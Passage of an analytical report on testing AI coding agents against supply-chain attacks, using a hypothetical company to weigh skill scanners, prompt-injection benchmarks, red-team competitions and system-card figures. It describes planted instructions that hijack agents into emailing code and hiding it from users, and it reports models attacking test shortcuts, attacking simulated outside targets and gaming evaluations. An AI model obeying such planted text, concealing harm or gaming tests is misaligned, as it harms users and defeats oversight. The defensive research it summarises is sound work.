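The two studies sometimes flag opposite habits. Liu and colleagues define leaving a skill's package versions open as a weakness, while a skill that pins an old version with a published flaw counts towards the 49.6%. A skill author who fixed the first problem by pinning whatever versions were on their computer could create the second.

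About half of the 26.1% are skills with only low-severity patterns, such as unpinned package versions. Liu and colleagues put 5.2% of skills in their highest tier, which they regard as likely malicious. But when they reviewed the 87 riskiest skills by hand, only 23 showed clear signs of malice. In their sample of 200, the scanner detected risky patterns with a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 82.5%, but many of these patterns are not attacks.

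In the ClawHub study, 381 skills, or 0.8% of the whole registry, had at least one confirmed problem, counting reachable package flaws, dangerous code and printed passwords. This share is a fairer comparison with the 26.1% figure, but the two still aren't directly comparable because the ClawHub count leaves out malice and most careless habits.

Liu and colleagues cite early research that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of tool servers and malicious tool descriptions in 5.5%. The same questions apply to these figures about what counted as a vulnerability or a malicious description, and who checked.

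### How often scanners miss malicious skills

Finding malicious skills is a separate problem, and scanners do badly at it. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 public collections of skills and set three aside for a hard test, which contained 839 malicious skills and 545 harmless ones. The study ran three off-the-shelf scanners on this test, as well as a simple text classifier trained on the other collections.

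| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Scanner B | 0% | 0.55% |
| Scanner C | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Trained text classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |

Scanner C flagged harmless skills about twice as often as malicious ones, so in this test an alert from it was evidence that a skill was safe. The classifier caught nearly every malicious skill, mainly because it flagged anything unfamiliar. The test put the scanners at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues gave them only each skill's main instruction text, without its scripts, and ran them in modes that don't use a language model.

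Scanners catch more malicious skills when a language model reads the whole skill, but they also flag more harmless ones. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular harmless ones. The best configuration caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the harmless ones, or 23%. An antivirus service flagged 4 harmless skills but caught only 21.6% of the malicious ones.

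At these rates, false alarms would outnumber real detections in a registry, where malicious skills are rare. Suppose that 16 skills in 10,000 are malicious, which is about the proportion that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. The best configuration would catch nearly all 16 but raise about 2,300 false alarms, so only about one alert in 150 would be real. The antivirus service would raise about ten false alarms and miss 12 or 13 of the 16. A registry could hardly review the best configuration's alerts by hand, and it couldn't rely on the antivirus service. Marlow has only five skills, so it can tolerate the best configuration's false alarms.

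A buyer should also ask which malicious skills a vendor used for its test. The antivirus service caught 87.9% of the collection's 703 skills published by real attackers. But 81% of those skills came from two accounts and most worked the same way, so a scanner that recognises one campaign gets a high score. Guo and colleagues made most of their other samples with a language model, then ran them to confirm that they worked. These samples cover many more kinds of attack, but nobody knows how closely they resemble future attacks.

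Using several scanners together is of limited help. Guo and colleagues also tested package checkers and prompt-injection detectors, and each kind examines only half of what a skill contains. Some pairings of the two caught almost all the malicious skills, but they also flagged most of the harmless ones.

ClawHub's scanners rarely flag the same skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills from the registry at the end of May. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, and in 81.9% of those cases only one did. All three flagged 0.69% of the skills. The registry's automated review, which also considers where a skill came from, classed 206 skills as malicious, including 50 that no scanner had flagged. No one checked the verdicts by hand, so the comparison can't show which scanner was right. Some of the researchers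 work for OpenClaw's foundation, and others for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the scanners checking for different things. One looks for known malware in a skill's files, another for dangerous patterns in its text and code, and the third for instructions that request too much power. If Marlow blocked only the skills that all three flagged, it would let nearly everything through. It should instead send each alert to someone who knows what that scanner examines.

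Marlow can also test a scanner before relying on it. The red team could write a dozen harmless skills that break Marlow's rules, mix them with skills the company already trusts, and count the misses and false alarms. A dozen is too few for a precise rate, but if the scanner passes ten of the twelve, Marlow will know not to treat a clean result as approval. A stranger's skill, such as the report skill, would then need human review and a longer sandbox run before any developer installs it.

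## Attacking the assembled agent and measuring the result

Marlow could check every skill, tool server and package in its inventory, find nothing wrong, and still have an assistant that emails Marlow's code to a stranger. The price list attack uses the code and mail tool servers as intended, so it doesn't depend on a flaw in either that a scanner could find.

Whether the assistant obeys a planted instruction depends on the model, its standing instructions and the program around it. For example, when Li and colleagues ran ClawHub skills with a live agent, most of the planted commands that ran did so because of the agent's own command tool, not the skill. The red team therefore has to attack the whole assistant, set up the way Marlow's developers use it.

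### The parts of a test

A test needs a task from the user, some content that the attacker controls, a harmful action that counts as success, and a judge that decides whether the action happened. Marlow's plan for the price list test already specifies the attacker's position and the harmful action. The team still has to choose a task, such as estimating the cost of a new server, and a judge, which can be a program that reads the mail and network logs.

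*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios with this structure. In one, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a single marketing email. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The user is less likely to notice this than, say, an unexpected payment, because it is close to what the assistant was already doing.

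The attackers in these scenarios could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. A stranger who edits a price list would seldom know as much. Marlow could run its test twice, first with testers who have only public information and then with testers who know how the assistant works. Comparing the results would show how much Marlow's safety depends on outsiders not knowing how the assistant works.

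A program can usually check whether the agent took the harmful action, but not whether its reply misled the user. To judge the reply, Dziemian and colleagues had a language model score it from 0 to 10 on each criterion. They chose the pass mark based on experience from earlier competitions, and a different one would have changed the number of successes somewhat.

Testers should also run the same tasks without an attack, because a low attack success rate can simply mean that the agent does very little. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares several models that anyone can download. On one test, attacks against Nemotron 3 Ultra succeeded 4.6% of the time, but the model completed only 21.7% of the tasks without an attack. Reflection's own model, Beam, had a similar attack success rate of 3.6% and completed 83.3% of the tasks.

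### Fixed tests, adaptive attacks and competitions

A fixed test uses the same attacks on every agent. *INFUSE* (2026), for example, combines 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios, and its results cover 19 models and 41,824 attacked runs. A substantial fraction of the attacks worked, and the more capable models were not reliably safer. Once built, a fixed test is easy to repeat and gives a fair comparison. Marlow could rerun one whenever it changes its model or a tool server, and a sudden rise in successful attacks would be a useful warning.

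A good score on a fixed, published test is less informative than a bad one, because real attackers can try other attacks and developers can train their models on the published ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness tests, meaning they score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for many AI developers, keeps its benchmark items private to keep them out of training data, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. That helps prevent models from being trained on the test, but a private test can still use a fixed set of attacks, which may not include those that real attackers try.

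In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero on fixed tests.

Reflection published both kinds of result for Beam. In a fixed test of 949 attacks that all used one message template, 3.1% succeeded, and a short warning in the agent's instructions reduced that to 0.3%. Gray Swan then attacked Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Individual attempts rarely worked, but Shade found at least one working attack in most of the prompt injection scenarios. The two tests used different tasks and different software around the model, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

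The results of an adaptive test depend on how strong the attacker is, so they are harder to compare. For instance, Gray Swan trained Shade's injection attacker against Claude models, so it may be less effective against other models. A buyer who sees a low attack success rate should ask who attacked the agent, how many attempts they had, and whether they could see its replies and try again.

Open competitions bring in many attackers and pay them for success. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that competitions give a better idea of what dedicated attackers can find, particularly against models that resist known attacks. But participants choose where to spend their time, and a few skilled people can produce much of the result. The organiser also sets the scenarios, so a competition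 could help Marlow choose a model but wouldn't show whether its own mail controls work.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan ran both of the large competitions with published results, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, and Dziemian and colleagues cover the second. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells red-teaming and monitoring tools, but staff from the government institutes and AI developers co-wrote the second paper.

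| | 2025 challenge | Competition published in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About a month | Three weeks |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| What counted as success | The agent broke a stated policy | The agent acted harmfully and, in most scenarios, also hid this from the user |

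In the 2025 challenge, indirect prompt injection succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct prompt injection 5.7%. The gap matters to Marlow because an attack through a supplier is usually indirect. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also gives a higher rate for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol (3.77%) than for direct ones (about 0.05%), though the two figures come from separate tests.

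The 2025 paper reports an average success rate of 12.7% for both kinds of attack, but dividing its successes by its attempts gives about 3.4%. The paper defines its rate by user session, and a session can contain several attempts, which may explain much of the difference.

The success rate in the 2026 competition also depends on whether it is calculated from attempts or submissions. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's reply, and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their attempts, and the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues' main figures are success rates per attempt, which range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

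Those figures would be higher without the concealment rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those passed the judge that checked its reply, which gives the 8.5%. Only about 24% of the harmful actions by Opus 4.5 passed that judge, so its 0.5% implies harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. Marlow should care about the higher figure, because the code has leaked even if the assistant admits to emailing it out. Concealment makes things worse by giving the attacker more time before anyone responds.

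Dziemian (2026) writes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that an attack counted only if the agent hid it. The paper's standard is a little less strict, because seven of the 41 scenarios used only the program that checked the agent's actions to score attacks.

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. With small changes, one attack template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

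Marlow's testers would therefore do well to start with attacks that have worked against strong models, but those are hard to get. Gray Swan published its testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL. It chose these attacks because they failed on every closed model, so a good score against them would mean little. The UK and US institutes have the full collection, and Gray Swan offers to run its complete benchmark on request.

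The rates that Dziemian and colleagues report are better understood as what a few hundred motivated people achieved in three weeks. The researchers call them an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because the attackers had more information than usual. But the attackers were sharing $40,000 in prizes, and someone trying to steal a company's source code might spend much more.

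Newer models have replaced the ones in both competitions. According to Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds in 2026, the latest in August. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an October relaunch aimed at agents offered $300,000 in prizes.

### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 39%. At 8.5%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 59%. Whoever controls Marlow's price list could change it every day and make 100 attempts in a little over three months.

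Real attempts are not independent, and this can greatly change how many scenarios attackers break by retrying. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios and 5% of single attempts succeed. If every scenario has the same 5% chance each time, attackers will break about 99 of them within 100 attempts at each. But if every attack succeeds on five scenarios and none succeeds on the other 95, attackers will break only those five, however many times they try.

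Published results for several models lie between these extremes. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
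| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula was fairly accurate for ten attempts on Opus 4.5 but badly wrong for 100, probably because attacks had already succeeded on the easy cases and the hard ones remained. Opus 5's results, from July 2026, are much better than Opus 4.5's, although the two sources may describe different versions of the test.

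The 2026 competition fits the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one attack should have succeeded in about 30 scenarios, but attacks succeeded in only 13. Participants didn't divide their attempts evenly, which explains some of the difference, and some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

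Earlier attempts can also make later ones more likely to succeed, because attackers learn. Successes against several models rose sharply after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants began reusing an effective strategy. Dziemian emphasises that successes kept accumulating with no sign of a plateau. This shows that attacks kept working, but not that participants kept finding new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact copies. One person submitted all 63 versions of the most widely successful template.

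A long list of successful attacks may therefore represent only a few methods. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger set of successful attacks may be one attack repeated. Marlow should ask its testers to group successful attacks by method and count both the methods and the attacks.

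The 2025 paper measured repeated attempts using 4,700 attacks selected from those that had succeeded in the challenge. With one query, models broke their policies in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models were close to 100%, and within 100 nearly all the agents had failed in nearly every scenario. If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of success, the rate would reach 89% after ten, so the measured rates rose at least as fast as the formula predicts. This is probably because the researchers had about 107 attacks per scenario, written by many people against many models, so when one failed the next was often a different idea. Since all of these attacks had already worked on some model, a team that has to invent its own will probably need far more than ten attempts.

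Opus 4.5 has at least five published attack success rates. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of competition attempts and in 35% of scenarios. Attacks that had already beaten some model succeeded 2.5% of the time. Attacks from a very strong set succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100 attempts. All five rates are correct, so readers can't interpret an attack success rate unless the report also states what the rate is a share of, how many attempts it covers, and which attacks were used.

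### How many failed attacks are enough

Marlow's price list test passes if nothing leaks in an agreed number of runs. The team can use the same formula to choose that number. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of no successful attacks in 300 independent runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 clean runs are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate compatible with no successful attacks is about 3 divided by the number of runs, so after 50 clean runs the true rate could still be 6%.

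The runs also have to vary. Testing one planted instruction 300 times would measure its success rate precisely but provide almost no information about other instructions. Testing 300 instructions once each wouldn't show how reliably any one of them works, because models don't respond the same way every time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many failed. A sensible compromise for Marlow might be 60 instructions with five runs each, though runs of the same instruction are related, so they provide less information than 300 independent runs would.

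No number of runs covers attacks the testers didn't think of. Willison (2026) makes this point about an assistant that had withstood 6,000 public attempts. The rule of thumb would put the attack success rate below 0.05%, but only for more attempts of the same kind, and a more sophisticated attack might still get through. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where one success could do irreversible damage. For Marlow, that is a reason to block unapproved outgoing mail even if the assistant passes every run.

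### Attacks that arrive in a skill

Most of these competition scenarios put the attack in content such as an email or web page. In *SKILLHARM*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that arrive in a skill, whose instructions an agent is supposed to follow. Their benchmark has 879 attacks across 71 skills, covering 12 kinds of harm, such as stealing data or damaging files. They ran it on eight combinations of a model and the program around it, and used a fixed check of the computer's final state to determine whether each attack had succeeded.

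| Type of attack | Number of attacks | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill is harmful from the start | 687 | 27.4% | 86.3% |
| The skill changes itself during one task and causes harm in a later one | 192 | 9.4% | 69.3% |

The rates are shares of attacks in the benchmark. They are far higher than the competition's 0.5% to 8.5%, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. Ning and colleagues built the attacks around files that agents were likely to open, then discarded attacks that couldn't work, while the competition's rates include every failed attempt. Still, the results suggest that an agent that resists malicious emails well could do much worse against a malicious skill.

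Some attacks also failed only because the agent never used the poisoned file. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's coding agent, had the lowest success rate for delayed attacks, at 9.4%, but the rate was 41.5% among runs in which it used the file. Marlow's testers should record whether the assistant opened the planted content and report separately the runs in which it didn't. Otherwise, a change that makes the assistant read its skills more carefully could make it less safe in a way the earlier tests didn't reveal.

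Developers may not notice a successful attack, because the assistant often finishes their work as well. Across six agents, the user's task also succeeded in an average of 48.1% of runs where an immediate attack succeeded and 37.9% of runs where a delayed attack succeeded.

The delayed attacks partly fill the gap that Chu found in benchmarks for attacks across sessions, though they use only 12 pairs of tasks and one way of changing the skill. Ordinary tests would miss such attacks. Testers usually restore a clean machine after each run so that one run can't affect the next, and this would erase the altered skill before it could do any harm. To test the report skill properly, Marlow's team would have to keep the skill's files after the first task, compare them with the originals, and give the assistant a second task that uses them.

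## Who does the testing, and what companies have published about it

Marlow could give its test plan to its own staff or to an outside firm, and the results might differ. The engineer who chose the mail tool server knows how it updates but would rather not find that it was a bad choice. An outsider has no stake in that choice but may spend the first few days learning what the engineer already knows.

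Companies use four arrangements for testing agents and the models inside them, and the largest AI developers combine all four.

| Arrangement | What the testers see | Cost in access | Independence | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house red team | Code, logs and unreleased versions; at a model developer, also the model's reasoning and training | Nothing leaves the company | Low, because the testers' employer decides what to fix and publish | From the first prototype onwards |
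| Automated attacker | Whatever its owner connects it to | A copy of the agent that it can safely attack, and a lot of computing | The same as that of whoever runs it | Continuously, including during training |
| Contracted outside evaluator | What the contract allows, sometimes only the agent's replies and actions | The company shares accounts or unreleased versions | Higher, but the company chooses the evaluator and sets the terms | Often in the last weeks before release |
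| Government institute | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off | The developer lets a government examine its most capable models | No commercial stake, but the institute needs the developer's cooperation | Mostly shortly before release |

A developer's in-house testers can start earliest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its testing of the new model, describes tests whose results could stop the company's own staff from using the model as a coding agent, followed by a period of restricted use.

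Outside evaluators usually have less time. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days later and a final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio was testing for biological misuse, not prompt injection, but an outside test of an agent could follow a similar schedule.

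The timetable gave OpenAI time to fix one important problem. SecureBio tested several versions of the model with different safeguards. An early version without the outer filters rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. A tester with only the finished product would have missed the problem, because every version with full safeguards had refused such requests from the start. Marlow could likewise give an outside tester one copy of its assistant with the mail controls on and another with them off, using fake data and a mail server that doesn't deliver messages.

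Without that kind of access, results can be hard to interpret. Reco, a security vendor, tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 against attacks that included compromised tool servers, and the two models earned nearly identical safety scores. But Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, which usually explained what looked suspicious. An outsider can't easily tell whether the model itself returned nothing or a separate filter removed its answer. The difference would matter to Marlow, because an empty response gives no warning that a tool server has turned malicious.

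### Automated attackers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In December 2025 OpenAI described an automated attacker for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by rewarding successful attacks. It writes a planted instruction and sends it to a simulator, which returns a record of how the browser agent would reason and act. The attacker then revises the instruction and tries again. In OpenAI's example, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter instead.

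OpenAI used the attacks to train a more resistant version of the agent and to improve the safeguards around it. It can read the agent's reasoning, which real attackers normally can't, so it hopes to find new attacks before they do. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

OpenAI has since built a more general attacker, GPT-Red. Building it took about as much computing as some of the company's largest post-training runs, which refine a model after its initial training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. Software can make far more attempts than a person in the same time, so the gap may reflect the number of attempts as much as their quality. OpenAI now uses GPT-Red in training its production models.

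GPT-Red's results fit *INFUSE*'s finding that more capable models are not reliably safer. TechRepublic reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family, compared with 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the smallest. The differences are modest, but customers who pay more for Sol get a model that was slightly more vulnerable in these tests.

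Google DeepMind published its own method in May 2025, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. In the main scenario, Gemini can read and send email, and its conversation with the user contains private information, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds if a planted email makes Gemini send that information to the attacker. Several automated methods generate wordings for the attack, test them and revise them based on the results. Some defences that did well against fixed attacks did much worse against attacks adapted to them. DeepMind then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks of this kind.

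Gemini 4 has replaced that model. The security vendor PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of office tasks, is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. This could mean that the model is very hard to hijack, or that other benchmarks rely on attacks it has learned to resist. PromptArmor also has a commercial interest in having the hardest test.

### Microsoft's red team and its tools

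Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. In its January 2025 paper, *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the team argues that automation lets testers test more broadly but people still have to judge which failures matter.

One of the team's cases is a conventional supply chain flaw. An application that used AI to process videos included an outdated copy of FFmpeg, an open-source video library. An attacker could have reached internal systems by uploading a specially made video. The attack did not depend on the model following planted instructions, and someone with no AI expertise might have found the flaw by scanning the application's package versions.

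In 2024 Microsoft released PyRIT, its red team's open-source program for automating attacks. PyRIT sends prompts to a target, varies their wording and scores the replies. In 2025 Microsoft added an AI Red Teaming Agent, based on PyRIT, to its cloud service. Marlow's team could use PyRIT to produce hundreds of versions of the planted price list. The team would still have to connect PyRIT to its assistant and write the check that reads the mail log, and those two tasks are most of the work specific to Marlow.

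### The figures in system cards

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, gives two comparisons with the company's previous flagship. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the figures are one version out of date.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own indirect attacks, from GPT-Red | 3.77% | 0.21% | Average failure rate per query |
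| 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions | 27.0% | 8.5% | Estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds |

Each row compares the two models on the same attacks, but the rows can't be compared with each other because one counts single queries and the other counts 15 attempts. Gray Swan's attacks are a fixed set from early 2026, so nobody had adapted them to Astra. OpenAI says Astra had its safeguards on for the Gray Swan test but doesn't say whether Sol did, so some of the improvement could come from the safeguards instead of the model.

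The size of the improvement depends heavily on the attacker. Failures fell by a factor of 18 against GPT-Red but only about three against Gray Swan's attacks. The two tests use different units, but that explains little of the gap. If the 15 attempts in the Gray Swan test were independent, the single-attempt failure rates would be about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, still only a factor of 3.5. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train Astra, so the model may have learned to resist that attacker in particular. The Gray Swan result is therefore the better guide for a company worried about outside attackers.

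Astra's 8.5% also isn't directly comparable with the 2.0% that Schneier reported for Claude Opus 5, although both are Gray Swan results for 15 attempts. Schneier reported 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI reported 27.0%, so the two tests can't have been identical. Scaling Astra's result by the same ratio gives about 6.3%, still well above Opus 5's, but the change in the test may not have affected every model equally.

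Anthropic has published more detail on how conditions change the result. VentureBeat reports these figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Computer with a graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Computer with a graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
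| Computer with a graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |

In the graphical setting, the model also used extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting. The coding result looks most relevant to Marlow, but it came from a restricted environment, which differs from a developer's machine with an email tool attached.

Digital Applied (2026), an agency's review of the Fable 5 card, gives a coding success rate of 0.41% for an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The increase from Opus 4.6's 0% to Opus 4.8's 2.09% doesn't show that Claude got worse, because the attacker or the scenarios may have changed. The review also doesn't specify whether the 0.41% is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If it is a share of attempts, attackers succeeded on average about 0.8 times per 200 attempts at a scenario. If it is a share of scenarios,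 all 200 attempts failed in more than 99% of them, which would be a far better result.

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, for which Anthropic reported the lowest attack success rate then seen on Gray Swan's benchmark. The newest versions are also paired. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and organisations doing legitimate security work can apply for access to Mythos. Marlow's testers might need to apply if they wanted a Claude model to help write attacks. They should also check whether a published figure is for Fable or Mythos, because the safeguards could affect the result.

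Some figures on leaked data come from tests with no attacker. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks that were deliberately confusing, with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions. GPT-6 Astra disclosed data it shouldn't have in 4.5% of cases when it had instructions on when to ask the user for approval, and in 4.3% without them. The instructions didn't reduce Astra's leaks, but they cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 14.1% to 8.8%. Accidental leaks matter to Marlow too, but it can't use these rates to estimate what a malicious supplier could achieve.

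None of these figures applies directly to Marlow's retrained model. Retraining can weaken a model's resistance to planted instructions, so even an excellent result for the original would be weak evidence about Marlow's copy.

### How much of this testing covers the supply chain

Companies have disclosed little about how their agents respond to malicious tool servers, skills and packages. The detailed examples from OpenAI's browser team and Google DeepMind both involve email. OpenAI's broader tests include some supply chain routes. TechRepublic lists code repositories and tool responses alongside emails, web pages and uploaded files. Gray Swan's attacks on Astra covered coding, tool use and computer use.

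But OpenAI combines the routes into one average. The card's section on prompt injection has no separate result for skills, tool descriptions or software packages, so a higher failure rate on one route could go unnoticed. For example, if 5% of the test attacks arrived in tool descriptions and 4% of those succeeded, they would account for 0.2 percentage points of Astra's 0.21% overall failure rate.

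Other published work from academics and vendors includes Ning and colleagues' tests of malicious skills and PromptArmor's benchmark, which also examines skills as an attack route.

Developers have disclosed more about agents that attack supply chains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a section of Anthropic's newest card on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries. This tendency doesn't show whether the model would install a harmful package that someone else had published.

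A buyer can ask the developer for attack success rates broken down by route. The most useful would be the rates for a skill with planted instructions, a tool server that changes after approval, and a package the agent finds for itself. If the developer has only a combined figure, Marlow's own tests should start with those three routes.

### The US and UK institutes

CAISI, the US institute, is part of NIST, in the Department of Commerce. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both study the risks of advanced models and test some of them before release. They began this work through voluntary agreements with developers, so their access has depended largely on developers' willingness to grant it.

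OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had tested ChatGPT Agent and found two conventional security flaws. By combining them with a hijacking attack on the model, CAISI could take control of the computer the agent was using about 50% of the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A team that tested only the model, or only the software, could easily have missed the combination. Supply chain testing needs the same mix of skills, because a malicious tool server can exploit both the model and the software.

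The US government can also affect how a developer releases a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the models to a small group of trusted partners and shared their names with the government. Such a request does not establish that a model is safe.

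AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and published the results in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Evaluators gave Astra a hacking exercise and watched whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. Another language model simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. To see what Astra would attempt, AISI turned off the filters that normally block such activity. Astra made unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

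Marlow can't hire either institute to test its coding assistant, but it can use what they publish, including the hijacking tests that NIST staff and AISI developed together. AISI's finding is also a reason to restrict what any assistant built on Astra can publish or install.

### Developers grading themselves

A developer that tests its own model chooses the attacks, the scoring and the figures in the announcement. Those choices can affect which model ranks higher. OpenAI and AISI, for example, ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders.

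OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and placed an improper shortcut in the software that ran the test. Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, Astra behaved worse than Sol. Both organisations tested without the cybersecurity safeguards, so those don't explain the difference, but the targets might. OpenAI's test had two planted services inside the testing system, while AISI's scenarios gave the model a simulated outside world to attack. A model could learn not to cheat on a test without also learning not to attack outsiders.

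Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement. OpenAI stated in the announcement that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket sells software supply chain security, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but it acknowledges that OpenAI disclosed the findings in the system card.

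OpenAI answers part of the objection in its card, stating that the absence of attacks in the shortcut test does not show that Astra would stay within every boundary. OpenAI built some of its other tests after Astra's training ended, so the model can't have trained on them. In its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to break its safety rules, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training.

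These are good precautions, and OpenAI should extend them to prompt injection. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, but the card doesn't describe a separate attacker for that test. If OpenAI kept one attacker out of training and published its success rate each time, readers could see how much of the improvement carries over to attacks the model wasn't trained on.

Outside testing helps, but the developer still influences it by deciding who gets access, to which version and for how long. A buyer who receives an outside evaluator's report should ask whether the evaluator could publish it without the developer's approval, because a favourable report means less if the developer could have blocked an unfavourable one.

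Companies also correct their cards after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in September, once to fix health scores that came from a misconfigured test and once to explain the limits of its alignment tests more fully. A buyer who relies on a figure should record the date of the card it came from.

### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes show signs of detecting that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI looks for it in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. The company uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result.

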